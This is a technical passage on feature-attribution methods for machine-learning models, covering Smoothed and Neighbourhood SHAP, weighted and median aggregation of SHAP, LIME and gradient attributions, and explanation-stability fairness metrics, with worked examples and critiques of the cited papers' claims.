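Smoothed SHAP is the correct answer to a slightly different question. Its attributions are the Shapley values for the value function

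$$v^{\text{smooth}}(S,x)=\mathbb E_{X'}\,\mathbb E_{X}\big[f(X'_S,X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $X'$ is a random input near $x$ and $X$ comes from the reference data. This makes sense if $x$ is only a measurement of the true input. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts fitness from body weight and other features. Scales can be inaccurate and weight changes during the day, so a person may care more about the attribution for a range of weights than for one reading.

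In that case each feature should have its own bandwidth $\sigma_j$. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend a value close to zero for fixed features such as age or season, and a positive value for volatile ones such as weight, temperature or wind speed. If all bandwidths are very large, every input gets the same attribution, which is the average over the whole dataset.

Separate bandwidths can prevent much of the error that AVA makes in the example. Suppose that $x_1$ is exact and $x_2$ is uncertain, and that the data contain (1, 0.5), (1, 1.5) and (2, 1). With $\sigma_1$ close to zero, (2, 1) gets almost no weight. The other two points are equally far from (1, 1), so their attributions, (2.75, 0.75) and (4.25, 2.25), average to (3.5, 1.5), which is the correct attribution for (1, 1).

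The results of the experiments on measurement error can be compared with a known correct answer, the attribution at the true input. In two of them, the model predicted bike rentals from season, month, hour and humidity, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues either replaced the hourly humidity with its daily average or added random noise to it. In the third, on the Adult dataset, only a person's age group was known. They smoothed over only the uncertain feature.

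| Uncertain feature | Mean squared error, SHAP | Mean squared error, Smoothed SHAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity (daily average) | 291.9 | 287.8 | 1.4% |
| Humidity (noise) | 195.0 | 190.7 | 2.2% |
| Age (age group) | 0.0037 | 0.0030 | 19% |

All three reductions are statistically significant over 5,000 runs, but only the one for age is large enough to matter much in practice.

### The bias from smoothing, and a case where the signs reverse

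If the input is known exactly, averaging over its neighbours biases the attribution. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues approximate this bias by a term that grows with the bandwidth and with the attribution's curvature (how quickly its slope changes) around $x$. But a larger bandwidth also reduces the variance, because more points contribute to the average.

Their formula implies practically no bias where the attribution is linear, but this holds only if the data are spread evenly around the input. For example, with $f(x)=x$, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the exact attribution is 1. If the data points are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, all three are equally far from the input, so at any bandwidth the smoothed attribution is the average of their attributions, 1.17. This kind of error is hard to avoid near the edge of the data, where most neighbours lie on one side.

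The bias can be large enough to change the sign of an attribution. One 42-year-old in the Adult data had a high income, but the model gave this a probability of only 0.09. In the exact explanation, age counted in favour of a high income and education counted against it. With a bandwidth above 1, Smoothed SHAP reversed both signs, because the model treated similar people differently. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues see the reversal as a useful sign of local instability, and it is useful to a developer who compares the two explanations. But someone who received only the smoothed version would wrongly conclude that age had counted against them in this prediction.

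They also looked for the bandwidth with the lowest error on each of five datasets. It was zero on Iris and between 0.03 and 0.1 on the others, but they describe these minima as insignificant. When the input is known exactly, smoothing did not make the attributions noticeably more accurate on any of the five datasets.

### Neighbourhood SHAP changes the reference data instead

Neighbourhood SHAP, from the same paper, also uses nearby points but keeps the input fixed. It replaces unknown features with values from the reference data, as the marginal option does, and gives more weight to values close to those of the input:

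$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_i K(x_{\bar S},x_{i,\bar S})\,f(x_S,x_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i K(x_{\bar S},x_{i,\bar S})}.$$

Ordinary SHAP explains why the prediction differs from the average over everyone. Neighbourhood SHAP explains why it differs from the average over similar cases.

A model with one feature shows how different the answers can be. Let $f(x)=x(4-x)$, which rises until $x=2$ and then falls. The input is $x=3$, with $f(3)=3$, and the data are the points 0 and 2, with $f(0)=0$ and $f(2)=4$. The bandwidth is 1, so nearly all the weight goes to the point 2.

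| Method | Comparison | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | output at 3, minus average over all data | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Smoothed SHAP | average near 3, minus average over all data | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP | output at 3, minus average near 3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

When Smoothed SHAP and Neighbourhood SHAP use the same data and kernel, their totals always add up to the SHAP total, here 2 + (−1) = 1. Neighbourhood SHAP therefore divides among the features the part of the prediction that Smoothed SHAP leaves unexplained. If the two totals have opposite signs, as they do here, the input is an exception among similar inputs.

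In bike-rental data, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution on a hot day (0.82 on a scale where the median was 0.50), while Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a negative one. Both attributions are consistent with the data, because rentals generally rise with temperature (a correlation of 0.47) but fall slightly as temperature rises among days about as hot as this one (−0.08).

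Neighbourhood SHAP also combines the input with fewer implausible values, which makes its attributions harder to manipulate. To test this, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used a model that predicted reoffending from race alone for realistic inputs but from an irrelevant column for inputs that looked artificial. For ten randomly chosen people, the irrelevant column had no effect on the Neighbourhood SHAP attributions, and race received a larger share than under ordinary SHAP.

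But Neighbourhood SHAP does not make explanations more stable. Its attributions shrink to zero as the bandwidth does, because an input hardly differs from its closest neighbours. A small neighbourhood also contains little data. In the bike model, the standard error of the attribution for the hour of the day was about 128 with ordinary SHAP. With Neighbourhood SHAP, it was about 582 at small bandwidths and fell to 131 at large ones.

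In a further test, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues replaced the most important 20% of features for each input with averages, retrained the model, and measured how much its performance changed. A larger change suggests that the explanation identified features that matter. They ran the test twice on each dataset, once with averages over similar inputs and once with averages over all inputs.

| Dataset | Averages over | SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP | Smoothed SHAP |
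|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | similar inputs | 0.276 | 0.364 | 0.233 |
| Adult | all inputs | 0.098 | 0.271 | 0.280 |
| Bike | similar inputs | 0.232 | 0.259 | 0.391 |
| Bike | all inputs | 0.189 | 0.312 | 0.306 |
| Boston housing | similar inputs | 0.349 | 0.389 | 0.177 |
| Boston housing | all inputs | 0.154 | 0.320 | 0.399 |

Neighbourhood SHAP beat SHAP in all six comparisons. Smoothed SHAP beat it in four and lost in the other two, which used averages over similar inputs on the Adult and Boston housing datasets. The figures have no error margins, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

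### Choosing the number of neighbours or the bandwidth

The choice of distance determines which inputs count as similar. If we measure the second feature of the example in units ten times smaller, the neighbour (1, 0.5) is 5 away from (1, 1) instead of 0.5. Its weight drops from 2/3 to 1/6, and AVA changes from (4.17, 1.5) to (6.29, 2.63), although neither the model nor the applicants have changed. Standardising the features prevents this. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues do so, and treat two different categories as 1 apart. They also warn that Euclidean distance can mislead when there are many features, and suggest using a random forest to measure similarity instead.

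There is little evidence on the best $k$ for AVA. In the 2019 tests, recall levelled off after about eight examples on Adult and Titanic. Beyond that point the result did not depend much on $k$, but this does not show that it was stable when the input changed. The completeness gap can be used to check the choice of $k$ for each input. In the example, one neighbour gives a total of 3.5 and two give 5.667, compared with the required 5. One can increase $k$ as long as the gap stays within a tolerance set in advance, but should also check the individual outputs. Here they are 3.5 and 10, and their combined total is close to 5 only because their errors partly cancel.

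Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend computing the attributions for a range of bandwidths and plotting them. This takes little time once the attributions of all data points are available, because a new bandwidth changes only the weights and requires no further model runs. They also suggest limiting the weights so that, for example, the closest quarter of the data receives at most three quarters of the total weight in Neighbourhood SHAP. In an experiment with Smoothed SHAP on handwritten digits, they used the largest bandwidth at which no single image had more than 75%, 80% or 85% of the weight. The explanations hardly changed visually but became considerably less sensitive to noise, mainly because there were fewer extreme cases.

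Measurement error is the best basis for choosing a bandwidth. If a scale is accurate to within a kilogram, smoothing over about a kilogram of body weight reflects real uncertainty, but smoothing over ten kilograms mixes in other people's explanations. For a feature without measurement error, such as the number of existing loans, the bandwidth should be close to zero. If the plot shows an attribution changing sign within the range of plausible bandwidths, the user should also see the exact attribution and a note that the model treats similar cases differently.

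## Choosing weights to combine several attribution methods

SHAP, LIME and gradient-based methods often give different attributions for the same prediction, and users rarely know which to trust. One option is to take a weighted average of the methods' attributions for the same model and input. Because the methods define importance differently, this average has no simple meaning. Its usefulness depends on how well it scores on evaluation metrics, which in turn depends on the weights.

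### Putting the methods on one scale

Without rescaling, a method with larger numbers can dominate the average even when the methods have equal weights. Suppose that SHAP gives the attribution (3.5, 1.5) and a second method, which uses smaller units, gives (0.1, 0.4). Their plain average is (1.8, 0.95), so feature 1 gets 65% of the total, although the second method gave it only 20%. If we first divide each attribution by its total absolute value, the two become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8), and their average is (0.45, 0.55), which ranks feature 2 first.

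Bhatt et al. and Vascotto et al. scale attributions to unit length, which preserves the signs. Thomas Decker et al., in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, take absolute values and divide by the largest, so every entry lies between 0 and 1. The attribution (3.5, −1.5) then becomes (1, 0.43), and the user can no longer tell that feature 2 lowered the output.

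If the signs are kept, positive and negative attributions can cancel in the average. This can hide a relevant feature, but Vascotto and colleagues also see an advantage in it, because it penalises features whose direction the methods disagree on.

Rescaling can cause instability when all attributions are small. The vectors (0.02, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.02) are only 0.014 apart, but 0.63 apart after scaling to unit length. Rescaling is unnecessary if every method satisfies completeness for the same output and reference, because each method's attributions then add up to the same total.

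### What a weighted average guarantees

Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in method $i$'s attribution when the input moves from $x$ to a neighbour $z$. In a convex combination with fixed weights $w_i$, the combined attribution changes by $\sum_i w_i\Delta_i$, and the triangle inequality gives

$$\Big\|\sum_i w_i\Delta_i\Big\|\le\sum_i w_i\|\Delta_i\|.$$

Averaging both sides over the neighbours shows that the combination's average sensitivity is at most the weighted average of the methods' sensitivities. Taking the maximum over the neighbours gives the same bound for maximum sensitivity. The proof requires that the weights are the same at $x$ and $z$ and that the combined attribution is not rescaled further.

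Bhatt and colleagues prove this bound for the average sensitivity of two methods, but then wrongly describe the combination as "at most as sensitive as any of the explanation functions taken alone". A constant explanation, such as (1, 0) for every input, has a sensitivity of 0. Combining it in equal parts with a method whose sensitivity is 1 gives a sensitivity of 0.5, which is higher than that of the constant explanation alone.

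They also propose to learn the weights by minimising average sensitivity over a dataset, and conclude that the best choice puts all the weight on one method. This conclusion holds for the upper bound on sensitivity, but not for sensitivity itself. With sensitivities of 2 and 1 and a weight of $w$ on the first method, the bound is $2w+(1-w)=1+w$, which is lowest at $w=0$, where the second method has all the weight. Any such bound is linear in $w$, so minimising it selects the most stable method.

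A weighted combination can have a lower actual sensitivity than any single method. Suppose an input has only one neighbour, and moving to it raises a feature's attribution by 2 under the first method and lowers it by 1 under the second. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the two changes cancel and the combined attribution stays the same. Minimising the actual sensitivity never does worse than the most stable method, at least on the data used for fitting, because the weights can always select that method alone.

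### The error of the plain mean

A similar bound holds for accuracy. If $g^*$ is the best possible explanation and $g_1,\dots,g_m$ are the attributions from $m$ methods, the triangle inequality gives

$$\Big\|g^*-\frac1m\sum_i g_i\Big\|\le\frac1m\sum_i\|g^*-g_i\|.$$

The error of the mean attribution is at most the average of the individual methods' errors. Bhatt and colleagues infer that aggregating does better than using one method alone, but the bound only shows that the mean does no worse than the methods do on average. For the model $2x_1+3x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the Shapley attribution is (3.5, 1.5). If that counts as the best explanation, a method that gives it has no error, and a method that gives (5, 0) has an error of 2.12. Their mean, (4.25, 0.75), has an error of 1.06, which is worse than using the first method alone.

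Averaging helps most when the errors point in opposite directions, as they do for the two feature orderings, (2, 3) and (5, 0). Attribution methods may instead share a systematic error, for example because they all use the same unsuitable baseline. In practice $g^*$ is also unknown, so nobody can choose weights by minimising this error directly.

### Fitting the weights to each prediction

Decker and colleagues minimise a score that they can measure, and fit new weights for every prediction. Let $r_i$ be the error that the score penalises in method $i$. For infidelity, this is the gap between the predicted and the actual drop in output after removing some features. For sensitivity, it is the change in the attribution after adding noise to the input. Because the weights sum to one, the combination's error is $\sum_i w_ir_i$, and its mean squared error is

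$$Q(w)=\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_i w_ir_i\Big\|^2=\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jA_{ij},\qquad A_{ij}=\mathbb E\big[r_i^\top r_j\big].$$

The diagonal entries $A_{ii}$ are the methods' own scores. The cross terms are positive if two methods tend to err in the same direction and negative if they tend to err in opposite directions. Minimising $Q$ over non-negative weights that sum to one is a quadratic programme. Since $Q$ is never negative, it is convex in the weights, and a standard solver can find its global minimum.

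For two methods with scores $a$ and $b$ and cross term $c$, we can solve it by hand. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first method a weight of

$$w^*=\frac{b-c}{a+b-2c},$$

and if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the nearer end is the best choice. The following table uses mean squared changes of 4 for the first method and 1 for the second.

| Cross term | Weight on the first method | Score with the best weights | Score of the plain mean |
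|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.9375 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With a cross term of −0.5, the less stable method should still get a quarter of the weight. With a cross term of 1.5, the second method should get all the weight, because the formula gives $w^*=-0.25$, which the constraint rules out. In general, the worse method is useful only if the cross term is smaller than the better method's score. The plain mean does not beat the second method in any row.

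Infidelity works the same way. In the example model at (1, 1), suppose we remove feature 1, feature 2 or both, with equal probability. The two methods are the Shapley value, which gives (3.5, 1.5), and gradient × input, which gives (5, 3).

| Removed | Actual drop | Shapley value | Gradient × input | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Feature 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
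| Both | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Infidelity | | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |

The Shapley value has errors only on single features and gradient × input only on the pair, so the cross term is 0. The best weights are 2/3 for the Shapley value and 1/3 for gradient × input, which give a combined attribution of (4, 2). This has lower infidelity than either method, but it sums to 6 instead of 5. Minimising infidelity can therefore violate completeness even without any rescaling.

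### The exact gain from disagreement

The triangle inequality gives only an upper bound, but for squared scores the gain has an exact formula. With $\bar r=\sum_i w_ir_i$ and $Q_i$ for the score of method $i$, expanding the square shows that

$$Q(w)=\sum_i w_iQ_i-\mathbb E\sum_i w_i\|r_i-\bar r\|^2.$$

The combination's score is the weighted average of the individual scores minus the disagreement between the methods' errors. In the first row of the table of cross terms, the weighted average is 1.75 and the disagreement is 1.125, so the combination's score is 0.625.

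More disagreement between methods doesn't always justify combining them, because it is subtracted from their weighted average score, not from the best method's score. In the last row of that table, equal weights give a weighted average of 2.5 and a disagreement of 0.5. The resulting score of 2 is still twice the second method's score.

For infidelity, the actual drop in output is the same for all methods and cancels in $r_i-\bar r$, so the gain depends on how much the methods' predicted drops differ. Decker and colleagues state their theorem in this form and also apply it to sensitivity, where it fails. Sensitivity compares the attribution at $x$ with the attribution at the perturbed input, which differs between methods and so doesn't cancel. The gain therefore depends on how much the *changes* in attribution differ between methods. Suppose two methods always give (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither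 ever changes, so both have a sensitivity of 0. With equal weights, the theorem as stated would subtract their disagreement of 0.5 and give a mean squared change of −0.5, which is impossible. The formula they use for fitting is correct, so this error does not affect their experiments.

They also limit how much the fitted weights can suffer from having few samples. With $k$ methods and $m$ samples, the score exceeds the best achievable one by at most

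$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, but the constant is large. $C$ is at least five times the largest possible squared error. With seven methods, 50 samples and 95% probability, the bound is at least 3.9 times that largest error, although no score can exceed the error itself. It cannot be informative with fewer than about 770 samples. Whether 50 are enough is therefore a question for experiments.

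### Combining several scores

Infidelity and sensitivity are both quadratic scores, with matrices $A$ and $B$, so minimising a weighted sum of them is also a quadratic programme, with matrix $\lambda_1A+\lambda_2B$. The user chooses $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to set the trade-off between the scores. In their joint weighting, Decker and colleagues divide each matrix by its overall size before adding them, which prevents the score with the larger numbers from dominating. However, the same $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ can still imply a different trade-off for each prediction.

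If the objective measured only sensitivity, the programme would give all the weight to a constant explanation whenever the candidates included one. Adding infidelity to the objective works against this.

Two of the further scores that Decker and colleagues present as suitable for the same programme don't fit it. One measures how much an attribution changes after randomising the model's parameters. It enters with a minus sign because a large change is desirable, and this makes the convex problem concave. The other measures complexity. It isn't quadratic because its formula depends on which entries of the combined attribution exceed a threshold, and that set changes with the weights.

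Low complexity is hard to achieve with weighted averages in general. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, the attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a complexity of 0, but their average has the maximum, $\ln 2$. Their proposed method, region shrinking, finds the mixture of each pair of attributions with the lowest complexity, then repeats this with the results. For a handwritten digit 4, it lowered complexity from 3.688 for the best single method to 3.208.

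A mixture of two attributions can have lower complexity, measured by entropy, than both of them only if they disagree on the sign of some feature. If all signs agree, each feature's share in the mixture lies between its two original shares, and entropy is lowest at one of the original attributions. If signs differ, a feature's values can cancel. For example, (2, 1) and (2, −1) each have a complexity of 0.64, but their average, (2, 0), has a complexity of 0, even though feature 2 is relevant under both methods.

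### Results on images

Decker and colleagues tested three sets of weights, fitted to reduce sensitivity (robust), infidelity (faithful) or both (joint). For each of 500 ImageNet photographs, they fitted the weights on 50 random perturbations and tested them on 200 new ones.

The sensitivity test combined seven methods based on gradients or similar signals: plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad, VarGrad (the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network. Guided backpropagation did not apply to MLP-Mixer. Average sensitivity, measured as a squared distance, was as follows.

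| Model | Best single method | Plain mean | Robust weights | Joint weights | Faithful weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 | 0.456 | 0.644 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.535 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 | 0.427 | 0.471 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 | 0.536 | 0.792 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 | 0.483 | 0.696 |

Robust weights lowered sensitivity by 14% to 29% compared with the plain mean, and by 15% to 32% compared with the best single method. They also gave the lowest maximum sensitivity on all five models, although they were not fitted to minimize it. The plain mean was less stable than the best single method on four of the five.

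The infidelity test used a partly different set of methods: gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, GradSHAP and three class-activation methods. Class-activation methods derive a coarse map of important regions from the activity of a late layer. The test removed features by blurring a randomly chosen 20% of the image. DeiT and SwinT are transformers, and the other three models are convolutional networks.

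| Model | Best single method | Plain mean | Robust weights | Joint weights | Faithful weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.678 | 2.514 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.956 | 2.729 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.467 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.407 | 0.339 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.341 | 0.335 |

Faithful weights reduced infidelity by 8% to 25% compared with the plain mean. The plain mean again did no better than the best single method on any model.

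Robust weights were less faithful than the plain mean on the three convolutional networks. Their infidelity was up to 1% higher, and their faithfulness correlation was lower, for example 0.339 instead of 0.370 on DenseNet121. They improved both scores on the two transformers. On all five models, robust weights had 9% to 21% higher infidelity than faithful weights. Faithful weights often lost more stability than robust weights lost faithfulness. They were less stable than the plain mean on four of the five models in the first table, with a sensitivity of 0.792 on MobileNetV2, compared with 0.586 for the mean.

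Joint weights beat the plain mean on both sensitivity and infidelity for every model. Their sensitivity was at most 8% worse than that of robust weights, and their infidelity was at most 5% worse than that of faithful weights. This makes them the safest of the three choices when neither score has priority. But the two tables use different sets of methods, so they don't show that the same combined explanation does well on both scores.

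Another test on ResNet18 measured how much the model's confidence fell after removing the pixels that each explanation ranked highest. Averaged over removal levels from 10% to 90%, robust weights scored −10.37, joint weights −10.25, the plain mean −9.57 and faithful weights −9.50 (lower is better). The faithful weights, which Decker and colleagues had fitted to a different measure of faithfulness, thus came last of these four.

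When the main tests were repeated on CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets, robust weights again had the lowest average sensitivity on all four, but on skin images the difference was small (0.389, against 0.390 for VarGrad alone). Joint weights had slightly higher infidelity than the best single method on two of the medical datasets. None of these results have error margins, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

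They also included an older alternative to the plain mean, which Rieger and Hansen proposed in 2019. It divides each feature's mean attribution by the standard deviation of that feature's attributions across methods, plus a small constant, so that features the methods disagree on count for less. Its scores were close to those of the plain mean. But the formula can reverse a ranking that all the methods share. Suppose two methods both rank feature 2 above feature 1, with attributions of (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.7), and the constant is 0.01. Feature 1 gets 0.5/0.01 = 50 because the methods agree on it exactly, while feature 2 gets only 0.8/0.11 = 7.3.

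### Which methods get the weight

The best weights varied from image to image, and for many methods they covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. They also differed between models. Using a single set of weights for all predictions would therefore lose part of the gain.

Adding more than three methods helped little. On ResNet18, sensitivity was 0.52 with two methods, 0.43 with three and 0.41 with all seven. The third method was guided backpropagation, the most stable single method on that model, so much of the improvement may come from adding one good method rather than from variety.

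The same procedure can combine several versions of one method. Decker and colleagues ran six versions of LIME, with two ways of dividing an image into regions and three settings for how few regions the explanation should use. Joint weights favoured the sparser versions more when the object filled less than a fifth of the image than when it filled more than 60%. The programme could also choose among SHAP attributions with different baselines, but a lower score does not show that a baseline suits the user's question.

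### Does this carry over to SHAP on tables?

There is little evidence for Shapley values. The closest method in the main comparison is GradSHAP, which averages gradients between the input and a set of baselines and does not evaluate subsets of features. It was included only in the infidelity test, where it was never the best method. The main sensitivity test included no version of SHAP.

A small additional experiment did use sampled Shapley values, together with LIME and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time. The experiment covered 100 images and one model, ResNet18. It applied these three methods to patches of the image instead of single pixels.

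| Methods combined | Average sensitivity, robust weights | Infidelity, faithful weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three gradient-based | 0.65 | 2.82 |
| Three that remove features | 0.49 | 2.92 |
| All six | 0.46 | 2.76 |

Combining both kinds of method gave the best result on both scores, but it improved on the better group alone by only 6% on one score and 2% on the other. Decker and colleagues don't report how much weight the Shapley values received, so how much those values contributed to the gains is unknown.

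Tables differ from images in ways that could affect the results. A table may have ten features instead of thousands of pixels, and a loan applicant needs to know whether her income counted for or against her. The experiments took absolute values, which discarded the signs that show this. A convincing test on tables would keep the signs and use the same reference data for all methods.

Sampling error could also distort the programme's weights. Suppose the exact Shapley values have a mean squared change of 1, but random errors raise the measured value to 4. If a gradient method has a mean squared change of 1 and the cross term is 0, SHAP gets a weight of 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it would get without sampling error. Fitting robust weights on 50 perturbations requires running every method 51 times, once on the original input and once on each perturbation. Averaging 51 runs of SHAP on the original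 input would cut the standard deviation of its sampling error by a factor of about seven, without mixing in any other method.

### Weights that change with the input

Weights fitted to each prediction can change from one input to the next, as AVA's do, so the bound for fixed weights no longer applies. If the weights are $w_i$ at $x$ and $w_i'$ at $z$, the combined attribution changes by

$$\sum_i w_i\big[\phi^i(x)-\phi^i(z)\big]+\sum_i(w_i-w_i')\,\phi^i(z).$$

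The bound covers the first sum. The second comes entirely from refitting and can be large even if every method is perfectly stable. For example, if two methods always give the explanations (1, 0) and (0, 1), moving half of the weight from one to the other shifts the combination by 0.71. Such shifts are most likely when several sets of weights score almost equally well, because a little noise in the samples can then change which set is chosen.

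In the appendix by Decker and colleagues, the fitting formula uses the same weights at the original and the perturbed input. The appendix does not specify whether the evaluation refitted the weights for each perturbed input, but the computing times suggest that it did not, so the reported sensitivities probably describe fixed weights. Fitting robust weights took 7.5 seconds per image on ResNet18, so refitting them for 200 perturbations of each of 500 images would have taken almost nine days on the graphics processor used for timing, and 26 days for VGG16.

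Real users would see the refitted version, because two similar applicants who each request an explanation would get separately fitted weights. The difference between their explanations would then include the second sum, so a fair test would fit the weights independently at both inputs. Alternatively, a single set of weights can be fitted on a separate sample of cases and used for everyone. This restores the bound and saves computing time, but loses any benefit of adapting the weights to each prediction.

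### Recent uses of the plain average

Equal weights remain common despite the better results with fitted weights. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues mainly compare voting rules for rankings, but they also average ten methods, including GradientSHAP and a SHAP version of DeepLIFT. They mask the 20 image patches that the explanation ranks highest and measure the classifier's performance, with a lower score indicating a better explanation. With ResNet-18, the average scored 0.37 on ImageNet and 0.57 on skin images, compared with 0.34 and 0.52 for the best single explanation. Averaging therefore does not guarantee an improvement, although a user would have to score all ten methods to know which one is best.

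Equal weights also appear in fairness research. *GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) measures whether a model's explanations are less stable for one group of people than for another. The method averages each person's SHAP and LIME attributions, perturbs the input, and records the mean total absolute change in this average, $\Delta$. The person's stability score is $1/(1+\Delta)$, and the metric for two groups is the difference between their average scores.

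To justify the average, they cite the second proposition of Bhatt and colleagues as evidence that it can be more stable than either SHAP or LIME. But that proposition shows only that the mean is the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the individual attributions, not how the mean behaves when the input changes. The first proposition is more relevant, but it only guarantees that the average is no more sensitive than SHAP and LIME are on average.

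Popoola and Sheppard do not mention any rescaling in *GESD*, so the method with larger attributions may dominate. The units also affect the metric directly. If $\Delta$ is 0.1 in one group and 0.2 in the other, the stability scores are 0.91 and 0.83, a difference of 0.08. Multiplying all attributions by ten gives scores of 0.50 and 0.33, a difference of 0.17, though the model's predictions are unchanged.

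A more basic problem is that a bound on sensitivity does not limit the difference between groups. Suppose SHAP and LIME attributions each change by 1 for every person. In group A the two changes are opposite and cancel in the average, while in group B they are identical. Each method alone gives both groups a stability score of 0.5, but the average gives group A a score of 1 and group B a score of 0.5, so averaging creates a disparity that neither method has alone.

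The results on a recidivism dataset are consistent with effects in both directions. The table gives p-values for a difference in stability between the groups, and a small value is evidence of a disparity.

| Model | SHAP | LIME | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, reweighted data | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Neural network | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

The average shows a disparity in the neural network more clearly than either method alone, but it hides one that LIME detects in the logistic regression. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that combining explainers captures disparities robustly, but the logistic regression result contradicts this. Also, no independent evidence shows which disparities are real.

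Popoola and Sheppard (2026) present a second metric in *MESD*. It covers groups defined by several attributes at once, such as Black women, and gives more weight to the least stable groups. It does rescale the attributions, dividing each by its total absolute value and keeping the signs. On the Adult data, SHAP alone gave the largest disparities, and an equal mixture of SHAP and LIME gave a disparity below the midpoint of their separate values. Popoola and Sheppard take this as confirmation that combining explainers stabilises them, but a smaller disparity is not evidence of greater stability, because two groups can have equally unstable explanations. They also cite Bhatt and colleagues (2020) for the claim that combining explainers reduces vulnerability to adversarial attacks, but that paper neither proves nor tests anything about such attacks.

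For an audit, it makes more sense to compute the metric separately for SHAP and LIME. If a bank gives its customers SHAP explanations, the audit needs to check whether those explanations are less stable for some groups. An average of SHAP and LIME can't show this, because no customer receives that average.

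## Using medians and rankings instead of averages

One bad run can distort an average. If three runs give a feature the attributions 1, 1.2 and 50, the mean is 17.4, which is far from all three, while the median is 1.2. Rankings also limit the influence of extreme values. Both do so by ignoring information that the mean uses, some of which may matter to the user.

### The closest explanation

Bhatt and colleagues derive means, medians and a ranking rule from one principle: choose the explanation that is closest in total to all the candidates. For candidates $g_1,\dots,g_m$, a distance $D$ and a positive exponent $p$, the combined explanation is

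$$g_{\text{agg}}\in\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{g}\ \sum_{i=1}^m D(g,g_i)^p.$$

The solution is the mean when $D$ is squared Euclidean distance ($p=2$) and the median of each feature when $D$ is the sum of absolute differences ($p=1$). If the candidates are rankings and $D$ is the Kendall-tau distance, which counts the pairs of features that two rankings order differently, the solution is the Kemeny–Young ranking.

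The values 1, 1.2 and 50 show how the choice of distance affects the answer. Moving the answer up slightly from 1.2 brings it closer to 50 but takes it farther from both 1 and 1.2 by the same amount, so the total absolute distance rises. This would also be true if the 50 were 5,000. With squared distance, a value's influence grows with its distance from the answer, so the 50 moves the answer towards it.

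### What the median costs

If fewer than half of the candidates are corrupted, each feature's median attribution stays within the range of the uncorrupted values. The median also avoids some harmful cancellation. For example, the attributions $v$, $v$ and $-2v$ average to zero, but their median is $v$.

Taking the median of each feature separately can break completeness. For example, the candidates (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5) each sum to 5, but their median is (0, 0, 0). This median minimizes the total absolute distance to the candidates, at 15 compared with 20 for the mean, but it assigns nothing to any feature. Minimizing the total unsquared Euclidean distance instead gives the geometric median, which is always a convex combination of the candidates and so sums to 5 whenever they all do. In this example it equals the mean, (1.67, 1.67, 1.67), but in general a corrupted minority of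 candidates still can't move it arbitrarily far.

The median is also a poor way to reduce sampling error. For normally distributed errors and many runs, its variance is about 1.57 times that of the mean, so it needs about 57% more runs to reach the same precision. With skewed or two-valued errors, it may not converge to the Shapley value. For the example model at (1, 1), the median of any odd number of single-ordering runs is either (2, 3) or (5, 0), never the correct (3.5, 1.5). Averaging the runs in batches and then taking the median of the batch averages largely solves this.

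The median is also not always more stable than the mean when the input changes. If three methods give a feature attributions of 0, 1 and 2, and only the middle value changes for a neighbouring input, from 1 to 2, the median moves by 1 and the mean by 0.33.

### Combining rankings

Suppose three of five runs rank the features A > B > C and the other two rank them B > C > A. To find the Kemeny–Young ranking, we take each possible order and count how many runs rank each pair the opposite way.

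| Order | A and B | A and C | B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B > A > C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| B > C > A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A > C > B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C > A > B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| C > B > A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

The order A > B > C has the lowest total. If we average the ranks instead (the Borda count), A gets 1.8, B gets 1.6 and C gets 2.6, which puts B first. A falls behind because it ranks last in two runs, while B never ranks below second. Kemeny–Young follows the majority on each pair where possible, while average ranks also reflect how far a feature drops in the other runs.

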